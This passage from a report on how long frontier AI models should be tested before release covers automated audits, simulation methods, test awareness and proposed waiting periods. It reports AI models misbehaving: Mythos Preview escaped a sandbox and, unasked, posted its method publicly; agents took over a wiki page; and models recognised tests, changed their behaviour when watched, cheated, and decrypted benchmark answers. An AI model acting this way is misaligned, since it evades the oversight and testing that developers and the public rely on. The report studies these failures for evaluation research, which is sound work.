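| Mythos Preview's drastic measures | Propensity | Looked for and missed | Perhaps, but more users would have helped more |
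| Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK | Capability | Apparently never looked for before launch | Probably not |
| Mythos Preview's attack on weakened AES | Capability | Apparently never looked for before launch; missed at first in later research | Probably not |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Propensity | Apparently not looked for as a safety risk | Probably not |
| GPT-4 Turbo's exploits | Capability | Made possible by a later scaffold | Only if testers had built a similar scaffold |
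| Cooperation between OpenAI's agents | Capability and propensity | Not looked for; staff saw early signs | Staff already had the signs |
| Flaws in OpenAI's isolated environment | Safeguards | Looked for and missed | Perhaps, with a strong enough model as the attacker |
| Astra's hacking ability | Capability | Found in time for release | A longer test was not needed to raise the alarm |

None of these cases involved testers who searched for a dangerous capability before release, ran out of time, and later learned that the model had it. The closest is where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that outsiders have used new scaffolds to reveal more hacking ability than pre-release tests had measured. The pre-release testers had looked for the right capability, but a better scaffold might have helped them more than extra days.

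More time can still help. A team with three weeks might try an odd idea, such as asking a model to attack an encryption method, that a team with three days would never get to. Under a tight deadline, people tend to run the tests they already have. A short testing window could therefore be one reason nobody looked for an ability, even though running the existing tests for longer would not have found it. Published accounts rarely record which ideas a team dropped for lack of time, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

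### The missing counts

The cases are also a poor sample, because companies chose to publish most of them and others can stay hidden. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Jeremy Kahn, Fortune, 2026) reports that evidence emerged in early September of a separate group of OpenAI's agents taking over a German wiki page. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident.

Nobody has published a count of the dangerous capabilities that pre-release tests caught, or of the models in which they missed nothing, so a list of misses isn't enough to calculate how often tests fail. Eight missed capabilities would be half the total if tests caught another eight, but 2% if they caught 392. Finding out whether short tests miss more than long ones would require separate counts for each.

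Even a complete list of known cases would leave out abilities that nobody has discovered yet. It would also make new models look better than old ones, because people have had less time to find anything in them. A list drawn up on the day Mythos Preview launched would have left out the model's attack on HAWK.

A simple comparison between long and short tests could also mislead. Anthropic introduced the 24-hour review because Mythos Preview seemed unusually capable, and earlier models had no such review. If developers test their most capable models longest, those models could produce the most discoveries after testing ended because they can do more, and longer testing would wrongly appear to cause those discoveries.

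## Evidence that faster testing can be enough

Testers can now do far more in a week than they could when OpenAI tested GPT-4. The outside experts on that project probably worked 500 to 2,000 hours in total over several months. For the alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview alone, Anthropic reports many hundreds of hours of expert time. Its staff read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, and its targeted tests produced tens or hundreds of thousands. The human effort may have been similar in the two projects, but people could not have produced that many transcripts by hand.

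The best argument for a short testing window is that calendar days measure only part of the testing effort. Software can run many of the tests, and staff can do much of the work before the final checkpoint exists. A model that closely resembles its predecessor may also need only a quick check.

### Automated audits

In an automated audit, an AI model does the work of a human red-teamer. Anthropic gives this model, the investigator, a short and usually human-written description of a scenario. The investigator fills in the details, and can write the tested model's instructions, play a user, and invent tools and their results. It can also insert a harmful reply under the tested model's name to see whether that model continues in the same way. If one approach fails, the investigator can rewind the conversation and try another. A separate judge model then scores the tested model's behaviour on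 several dozen measures, such as deceiving users or helping with fraud.

If each of the 2,300 sessions in Anthropic's audit took a person an hour, the audit would take more than a year of full-time work. Computers can run the sessions at the same time, and Anthropic can reuse its 1,150 or so scenarios for the next model.

An audit can uncover capabilities as well as propensities. In one session, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher. The model showed it was capable of escaping when it found a way to reach the wider internet from a system that was supposed to connect to only a few services, and it emailed the researcher. It then revealed a propensity by posting details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

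The quality of the investigator matters as well as the number of sessions. Anthropic used to give this job to an older model, to reduce the risk of a model judging its own answers too leniently. But Mythos Preview, when tried as the investigator, drew out surprising and worrying behaviour more effectively than older models, and in more realistic scenarios. Anthropic therefore ran the audit twice, once with Claude Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview in both roles. The two runs differed in their detailed findings but gave the same overall comparison between models, and Anthropic saw no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself.

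A day of auditing with a better investigator can therefore reveal more than a day with an older one, and running many sessions does not guarantee a thorough audit. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview included an enlarged audit and still missed the model's worst behaviour. Anthropic has since let the investigator give the tested model real tools on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of the company's own code.

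Some of the newer scenarios continue real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early Mythos Preview had behaved badly. Anthropic acknowledges that a new model could look safer than it is if it behaves just as badly but in different situations, though the company doubts this affected its results much. Audits are also less useful when the judge cannot check the answer, as with a laboratory procedure.

### Deployment Simulation

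Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI published in June 2026, forecasts misbehaviour by replaying ChatGPT conversations on an unreleased model. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. They count known kinds of misbehaviour in the new model's replies and search automatically for new kinds. After release, they repeat these measurements on real conversations to check the forecast.

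The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, it forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed those forecasts before looking at the results.

The best-known result is that the simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), counting only cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of 13 (54%), hardly better than guessing. If the 13 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the simulation's accuracy would be 64% to almost 100%.

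All 13 cases involved disallowed content, such as sexual material, because that is the only category in the comparison that OpenAI's usual tests cover. When Williams and colleagues added misaligned actions, such as lying about using a tool, the simulation's accuracy was 84%.

The simulation did less well against the simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. It was more accurate than that forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but its overall score was no better. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the simulation was more accurate for 8 of these. The method is therefore most useful when a new model differs from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

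OpenAI argues that coverage now depends on computing power rather than staff time, because once the system exists, the company can simulate more conversations without writing new tests. When Williams and colleagues tried the method on older releases, they found it would have revealed GPT-5.1's habit of using a web browser as a calculator before that model came out. This was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. The result is encouraging, but the habit was fairly common and so relatively easy to find.

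Simulation is much worse at finding rare catastrophic failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The main study also simulated only one reply per conversation and left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and programmers who use the model through OpenAI's interface.

The method can also miss dangerous capabilities because people ask a model for things they think it can do. Conversations with an older model may therefore include few requests that would reveal a new ability. A model that had learned to break into well-defended systems could answer a million questions about recipes and homework without revealing that skill. OpenAI presents the method as a supplement to red-teaming and targeted tests.

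Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return. Letting an unreleased model use the real tools could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had worked with coding agents. They showed a third model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was real. With a basic imitation, it chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, the code, past tool results and read-only versions of online services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

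Outside evaluators generally have no access to private conversations, as OpenAI points out in a companion post. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outside team could use WildChat for a quick, rough check of ordinary behaviour.

### Testing during training

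A developer can also shorten the final testing window by starting tests earlier. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview continuously during post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. A team that works this way already has working tests and earlier results for comparison when the final checkpoint is ready.

METR's two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how this helps and how it can go wrong. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and a later one on 7 November, which OpenAI confirmed as final on 11 November. On 12 November, METR learned that a bug might have affected its results from the final checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It shared a preliminary report with OpenAI on 14 November. All the results in its published report date from after the warning, except those METR attributes to an early checkpoint.

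METR probably recovered so quickly because its tasks and scaffold were ready. It had also read failed runs from an early checkpoint to find broken or unclear tasks, and that work remained useful because the faults were in the tasks rather than the model. But the bug used up much of a short testing window, and a team with only a week might have had to publish the doubtful results or none.

Measurements of the model itself are less likely to stay valid. A developer can check for changes by giving both checkpoints the same tests. On the easier hacking challenges, o1-preview's score rose from 27% to 43%. If the results were independent, about 130 challenges per checkpoint would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large at the usual 5% significance level. Computers can run that many short challenges quickly. If the scores match, the earlier work is probably still a good guide to that ability;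 otherwise, the team needs to repeat much of it.

Propensities can change during training too. *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？* (钟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, describes an OpenAI experiment on checkpoints from the training of o3. Researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, which taught one copy that graders preferred a certain programming style and the other copy the opposite. They then compared how often the two copies used that style to measure how much a belief about the grader affected the model's behaviour.

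This difference grew from early checkpoints to late ones. When the documents instead set users' preferences against developers', the difference stayed close to zero. What late checkpoints believed the grader rewarded also affected how likely they were to keep a promise not to use a forbidden tool. An early checkpoint keeping its promises would therefore be weak evidence about whether the finished model will.

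Safety training can have a similar effect. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that some alignment training at least doubled o3's evaluation awareness. Developers who add such training late should repeat their behavioural tests afterwards, even if the model's abilities have hardly changed.

Outside evaluators have usually had little chance to start early, but this may be changing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models, safeguards and monitoring, with a secure on-site workspace. Evaluators who already know a company's systems could spend more of the final testing period on the new model.

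### Trends and safety margins

Testers need less time if they can predict roughly what a new model will be able to do. If its predecessors improved steadily, a quick run of standard tests can show whether the new model is close to the trend. Testers can then estimate how wrong the measurement would have to be for the model to be dangerous. If it would have to be off by a factor of seven, a few missed improvements to the scaffold probably don't matter.

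METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on such a margin. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, a modest increase on GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes and in line with the trend. METR considered even 20 hours too low for dangers such as AI speeding up AI research tenfold.

If a time horizon h doubles every d months, it reaches a threshold T after d × log₂(T / h) months. Growing from 2.7 hours to 20 hours takes about 2.9 doublings, which would take 20 months if the horizon doubled every seven months, or just under 12 if it doubled every four. If the horizon started at 5 hours 50 minutes, the top of METR's confidence interval, and doubled every four months, it would reach 20 hours in only seven months.

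METR's own projection was more cautious than this simple formula. METR resampled its data many times, estimating both the model's time horizon and the rate of growth each time. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. Its worst case for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, which only 2.5% of the projections exceeded.

METR had other reasons for treating 20 hours as safe. It argued that reviewing and understanding code takes people more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, so an AI whose code needs such review cannot make research ten times faster, however quickly it works. METR had also found that agents do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks still made catastrophic mistakes when they tried to stock a vending machine.

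METR had a track record of only about eight months with such projections. Later results suggest that its worst case was not very pessimistic. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, close to the worst case it had projected for OpenAI's models two months later. The June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended too heavily on how METR counted cheating to show whether the projection held.

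Progress can also depart from the trend. Anthropic found that capabilities had improved faster with Mythos Preview than with its earlier models. It attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up its research, and concluded that the model was still below its threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any previous model.

A quick test can reveal such a jump once the model exists, if the test measures the right ability and its tasks are hard enough to show the improvement. Predicting the jump is much harder. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher risk threshold for biology, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. METR's report supports his doubt in its own field, because its projection assumed no major breakthrough.

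A developer could use the trend to decide how long to test. A model close to the trend, with a wide margin below every threshold, would get a short test, and one well above the trend would get a longer one. This works only if the developer is willing to delay the launch when the short test gives a surprising result. This approach also misses abilities that nobody has been tracking. Before Mythos Preview found the attack on HAWK, there was no established trend in breaking new signature schemes to compare it with.

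### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness weakens the case for short tests, because automated audits and standard test suites are often easy to recognise. But repeating a recognisable test for another month may add very little, so the case for long tests is weaker too.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from a test. They also measured how often it had reasoned about graders or oversight while working.

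| Material | Classed as a test | Reasoning about graders or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming, or secretly pursuing unwanted goals | Almost 100% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 29% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 1.5% |

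A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. But suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real sessions and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 5% of tests, testers need about 316 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour, and if it recognises 99%, they need about 30,000. Making the tests realistic enough to lower recognition from 99% to 5% would then help as much as running 95 times as many sessions.

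Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded when an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six responded appropriately less often in OpenAI's tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially. A false description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. For example, a model that thinks a test is about persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

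A small experiment with two of Anthropic's models is consistent with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Because the line mentions behaviour, it reveals the purpose of the test as well as its existence. The work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, so it is only a first indication that newer models react more strongly.

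Developers often report how common evaluation awareness is without reporting its effect. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this criticism of Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But according to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the audit's results for evaluation awareness, and more sessions of the same kind wouldn't help.

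Capability tests have the same problem. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers, which would make it look more capable than it was. A model could also hide an ability. METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to recognise its tasks easily, so it examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. METR found no sign of deliberate underperformance but called this evidence weak. The automated monitor it used for part of the work had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier check.

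OpenAI's latest account of its methods, *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, treats no single test as enough. It combines fixed tests for known risks with monitoring during training and internal use, Deployment Simulation and adversarial audits, and explains the limits of each. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a news summary, OpenAI finds that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may give the answers that evaluators expect. The summary advises test builders to make tool responses and data realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

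Some clues that a model is being tested are easy to remove. GPT-5.2 often identified tests from exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py", and a tester can change those in minutes. A convincing company network, with believable files and tools that respond consistently, takes much longer to build. Evaluators can do most of this work before a new model arrives, using its predecessor to look for clues. But a more capable model may notice clues its predecessor missed, and evaluators then need enough time with it to find and remove those clues and rerun the test.

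## Minimum testing periods and the reasons given for them

Testing a new model needs about four weeks, according to two documents from 2025: the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and AEF-1, a standard that outside evaluators wrote for their own work. In late 2026, company leaders and researchers proposed waits of 10 to 90 days before a company can use its new model internally. These numbers are expert judgements, some of them about how fast AI should develop rather than how long testing takes.

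### Twenty business days

Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to give testers enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. Appendix 3.4 calls "a period of at least 20 business days" appropriate "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Systemic risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over AI.

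The 20 days are an example, not a fixed minimum. The time has to suit the risk, the test and how new the test is, so a company could defend a shorter period for a mature test and might need a longer one for a new method. The same appendix also calls for engineers to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores, and for enough computing to run long tests and repeat them, so a company that allowed 20 days but too little computing would still fall short.

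The drafters give no calculation for the figure of 20 business days. They also use it as an example of how long a public call for outside evaluators might stay open, which is unrelated to how long it takes to find a dangerous capability. They may have chosen it simply because it is about one working month.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may also show compliance in other ways. The Act's rules have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Another regulation, in force since 10 August, covers the Commission's own tests of models and proceedings that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life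 Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A company would not break the law merely by testing a model for only two weeks, though the Commission could treat so short a test as a sign of poor risk assessment.

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include the biosecurity group SecureBio. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a set of "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. According to the passage that miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". The standard does not legally bind developers, but an evaluator who has adopted it can ask for four weeks, and can decline the work or disclose the shortfall if the developer offers only one week.

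AEF-1 was written by evaluators, who know how long their work takes but also benefit from longer access. Its figure is close to the month that METR aimed for in its 2024 protocol, but that month was a design target and was not based on observing that new discoveries became rare after four weeks. Neither the Code nor AEF-1 cites such an observation.

### Whether recent tests lasted that long

Among the outside evaluations described earlier, only METR's access to GPT-5 lasted 20 business days. Longer tests predate the Code. According to miclchen, OpenAI began giving outside red-teamers versions of GPT-4o in early March 2024, about two and a half months before its release, though individual testers may have had access for less time.

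SecureBio helped write AEF-1, yet its tests of GPT-5.5 covered only six weekdays. This doesn't necessarily breach the standard, because "often" allows exceptions and GPT-5.5 may not have counted as substantially novel. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a test was too short when the wording is this loose.

It is also hard for outsiders to check whether companies follow the Code. Signatories must give outside evaluators adequate time, but the 20-day example also covers a developer's own testers, and developers rarely publish how long their own testers had. A company may also skip outside evaluation if a new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. All the testing periods that miclchen lists predate August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules.

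Charnock and colleagues propose matching the depth of access to the size of the change, with basic access for a minor update and much deeper access for a large jump in ability. They add that longer tests can protect a developer from false alarms, because evaluators have time to rerun a test that seems to show a danger. With longer tests, the developer has to assign staff to support the evaluators for longer and may have to move a release date.

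### American laws and bills

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, require large developers to publish risk assessments before they release a frontier model, but neither law sets a minimum number of days for testing. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, lists what the assessments must cover, including evaluations and the role of outside evaluators.

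The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a 2026 agreement with AI companies, is more relevant to evaluators' access than to how long they have to test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), credits it with encouraging steps like his company's use of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. These evaluators could start testing before a model is finished, which might matter more than an extra week at the end.

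California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December 2026. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would bar the largest developers from using a frontier model to automate AI research until a certain time after they last changed its weights. The bill doesn't yet specify how long. During the waiting period, a developer could still test the model, run it for safety work and sell it to customers, so the bill would not guarantee any testing before public release.

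Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, which wants AI development to slow down, and they advised one of the bill's co-sponsors. They point out a serious gap in the bill. The wait applies only to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and a new model just below that limit may be better than the older, larger models that have completed the wait. A company could then do its research with new models below the limit and never have to wait.

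### Waiting before a model helps to build its successor

Amodei's essay outlines a federal law with a similar wait. A company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen this period substantially. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

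Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's commitment not to use a model that advances the frontier in research on improving future models for 14 days after training it. The wait could get longer, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026).

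Amodei proposes the wait of 60 to 90 days mainly to slow development. He compares it to the control rod of a nuclear reactor, because it would keep AI-driven research from speeding up out of control. He lists testing separately in his outline, with government agencies or licensed organisations to test every frontier model, so the 60 to 90 days are not an estimate of how long testers need.

A wait can serve as both a testing period and a speed limit, but these purposes conflict once testing gets faster. If automated audits let a team do four weeks of testing in one, a four-week testing period could shrink to a week without reducing the amount of testing, but a speed limit would have to stay as long as before. A speed limit also works even if nobody tests the model during the wait, while a testing period is worthless without staff, computing and a plan.

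Anthropic's 14-day period is far longer than its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, but it restricts less. It bars staff from using the model for research on future models instead of limiting access to a small group, and they may use it for other tasks from the first day. Mythos Preview took its drastic measures during complex internal work, some of which might not count as research on future models.

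### Ten days, rising towards 90

Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a waiting period explicitly for testing. A legislature would set the period at 10 calendar days at first, possibly rising to 90. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. Until the period ended, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing.

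The hash is meant to address an old complaint that developers test one checkpoint before release and then use another. Under Wang's rule, a company that trained the model further would have to file the new version and wait again, though it could keep training during the wait. Wang considered blocking this training too, but thought developers would then submit fewer checkpoints and improved methods would accumulate during the delay.

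She argues that the number should rise because more capable models develop problems "that are harder to surface in short periods", such as those involving groups of agents working together, long tasks, and memory that lasts between sessions. Long tasks fit her argument best, because a run that takes days can be repeated only a few times in a short window. Cooperation between agents fits it less well, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed less than a week, and the test had to let many of them reach one another.

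OpenAI also had trouble with a model trained for long-running work, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. When some staff used the model, it failed in new ways that the existing tests had not shown. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. This supports Wang's view that such problems are hard to find in advance. But her rule would postpone the staff use that revealed these problems, unless it counted as safety testing, and running the old tests for longer might not have revealed them.

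The rule could also give testers too many checkpoints to test at once. If a developer filed a checkpoint every week, a 10-day wait would leave one or two under test at any time, and a 90-day wait would leave about 13. Testers would have to reuse results from one checkpoint to the next or give each a small share of their attention. Wang mentions starting the waiting period at a checkpoint sufficiently similar to the final one. That would reduce the testers' workload, but someone would have to show that the two were similar enough.

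### How much each period would find

The table gives the chance of finding a capability within each of these periods if it takes an average of 10 days, 60 days or a year to find and testing continues throughout. The chances are calculated with the constant-chance formula from the section on detection, 1 − e^(−w/m).

| Period | Who proposes it, and for what | Average 10 days | Average 60 days | Average one year |
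|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Wang, before any internal use | 63% | 15% | 3% |
| 14 days | Anthropic, before use in AI research | 75% | 21% | 4% |
| 20 business days (28 days) | The EU Code and AEF-1, as time for testers | 94% | 37% | 7% |
| 60 days | Amodei, before use in AI research | Almost 100% | 63% | 15% |
| 90 days | Amodei's upper figure, and Wang's | Almost 100% | 78% | 22% |

Lengthening the wait from 14 to 60 days adds about 24 percentage points in the first case, 42 in the second and 11 in the third. Extra weeks help most with capabilities that take a month or two to find. They help less with easy ones, which testers have mostly found already, and with very hard ones, which testers will probably miss anyway. To choose a period on this basis, a rule-maker would need to know how many dangerous capabilities fall into each case.

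### Too much delay, or too little

Most published critics of these waiting periods think they are too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had argued earlier that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but by this estimate his waiting period would cause a much shorter delay.

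The delay is longer than a single waiting period because each successive model has its own. Researchers limit the delay by continuing to work with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

Lifland used the same group's model and reached similar figures, which he calls highly uncertain. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 produced a median delay of about two months for an AI that could fully automate AI research, and three and a half to five months for one that could do nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait delayed them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic is also delaying a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks, but in the model this delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The two analyses agree partly because they share a model, so their agreement is little evidence that it is right.

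Häggström, who wants development to stop, compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI needs six more generations of Claude to become extremely dangerous, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge that limiting the share of computing spent on improving AI would work about as well as a wait before deployment, or slightly better, though they would ideally combine the two. A limit on computing slows research immediately, but it doesn't guarantee testers any time with a finished model.

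These objections are much weaker when the purpose of the wait is testing. If research continues almost as fast with the previous model, a wait is a poor way to slow research, but it also lets a company spend two months testing with little loss of research progress. A rule that also delayed public release would do more harm, because the company would lose sales and its customers would go without a better model.

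### Delaying only public release

A company can test a model for months before public release while using it internally from the first day. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, names three dangers that testing before public release does little to prevent: theft of the model's weights, secret misuse by employees, and the model itself pursuing unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research. METR still considered testing before release necessary, but it wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to put more effort into forecasting, security and monitoring.

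*Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and warns that delaying only public release may do harm. Suppose a company uses a new model to build a more capable one, which it then releases. If the second model tries to seize power, the disaster happens after release, but the first model has already shaped the second one's goals inside the company, so a delay at the point of release comes too late. Such a delay also widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about, leaving governments, outside researchers and defenders less time to react.

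The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that release lets rival companies use the model to speed up their own research. Its author expects the balance between attack and defence to be worse in biology than in hacking, although refusals can block biological misuse with less harm to defenders. The author leans towards early release but is far from certain, and thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it. The author formed that view before the model's attack on HAWK became public. If Anthropic had released the model earlier, somebody else might have found the weakness sooner, and might not have told HAWK's designers.

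In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. This wait could reveal propensities that show up in everyday use, such as GPT-4o's flattery. But if a model can help make biological weapons, the person who discovers this might be someone who wants to make them. Patel's rule would therefore need a separate test of dangerous capabilities before the 90 days begin.

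### A fixed period or a stopping rule

Wang mentions that a wait could last for a set time or until the developer meets a condition. An obvious condition is that the results have stopped changing. METR's rule for ending the practice tasks works like this, and so does the advice to raise a model's token budget until its score levels off. Such a rule would let a minor update through quickly and hold back a model for as long as testing kept producing surprising results.

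However, testers can easily mistake a quiet period for a sign that they have found everything. If a capability takes an average of 60 days to find, a team that hasn't found it yet has an 89% chance of not finding it in the next week, so a rule that ended testing after one quiet week would usually end it too soon. The quiet period would have to last about 180 days, three times the average, to reduce the chance of missing this capability to 5%. Results can also stop changing because testers have run out of ideas, as happened for a time on InterCode-CTF.

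Developers could also choose tests whose scores level off early. A company in a hurry might run a familiar set of benchmarks, see the same scores twice and declare the condition met. The best reason for a fixed period is that an auditor can check a date far more easily than a claim that nothing remains to be found. A fixed period also removes the temptation to hurry, since the company gains nothing by finishing early.

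A rule could set a minimum number of days and extend testing whenever testers were still making serious discoveries near the end. The Code allows for this because it ties testing time to the risk and the novelty of the method, but it does not define what would trigger an extension. Neither the 14-day commitment nor Wang's proposal makes the length depend on what testers find.

### Deadlines in drug approval

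Nobody has measured how deadline pressure affects the testing of AI models, but researchers have measured it for medicines. Under a 1992 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects fees from drug companies and works to target dates for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, a 2008 paper by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the New England Journal of Medicine, found that approvals clustered in the weeks just before the deadlines. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

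| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved near a deadline as for other drugs. For example, if 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 10% of those approved near a deadline would be. The interval is wide because safety withdrawals are rare. In this example, its ends correspond to withdrawal rates of 2.6% and 36%.

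The FDA disputed the study and its data. There were so few withdrawals that moving a handful of drugs from one group to the other could change the result a good deal. In a 2012 paper in the American Journal of Political Science, Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. Their evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

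Neither study could assign deadlines at random. Difficult applications may take longest to review and so reach the deadline more often. If so, some of these drugs would have caused more problems no matter how long the FDA took. The bunching is harder to attribute to anything but the deadlines, because it began when they were introduced.

The FDA comparison supports the general point that officials decide differently, and may decide worse, when they have a deadline, but the size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI. FDA reviewers read the results of trials that companies have already spent years on, while AI testers often have to produce the evidence themselves during the testing period. The FDA is also independent of the companies it regulates, whereas an AI developer sets its own launch date and can move it. The pressure on AI testers could therefore be weaker or stronger, depending on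 how willing the company is to wait.

The FDA's deadlines set a maximum time for review, while the Code and the proposed waits set a minimum time for testing or waiting. But a minimum can become a deadline if a company plans its launch for the first day the rules allow. Its testers will then face the same pressure on day 20 that they now face on day five, though they will have done more of the work. Testers would be better protected if the company waited for their report before announcing a launch date.
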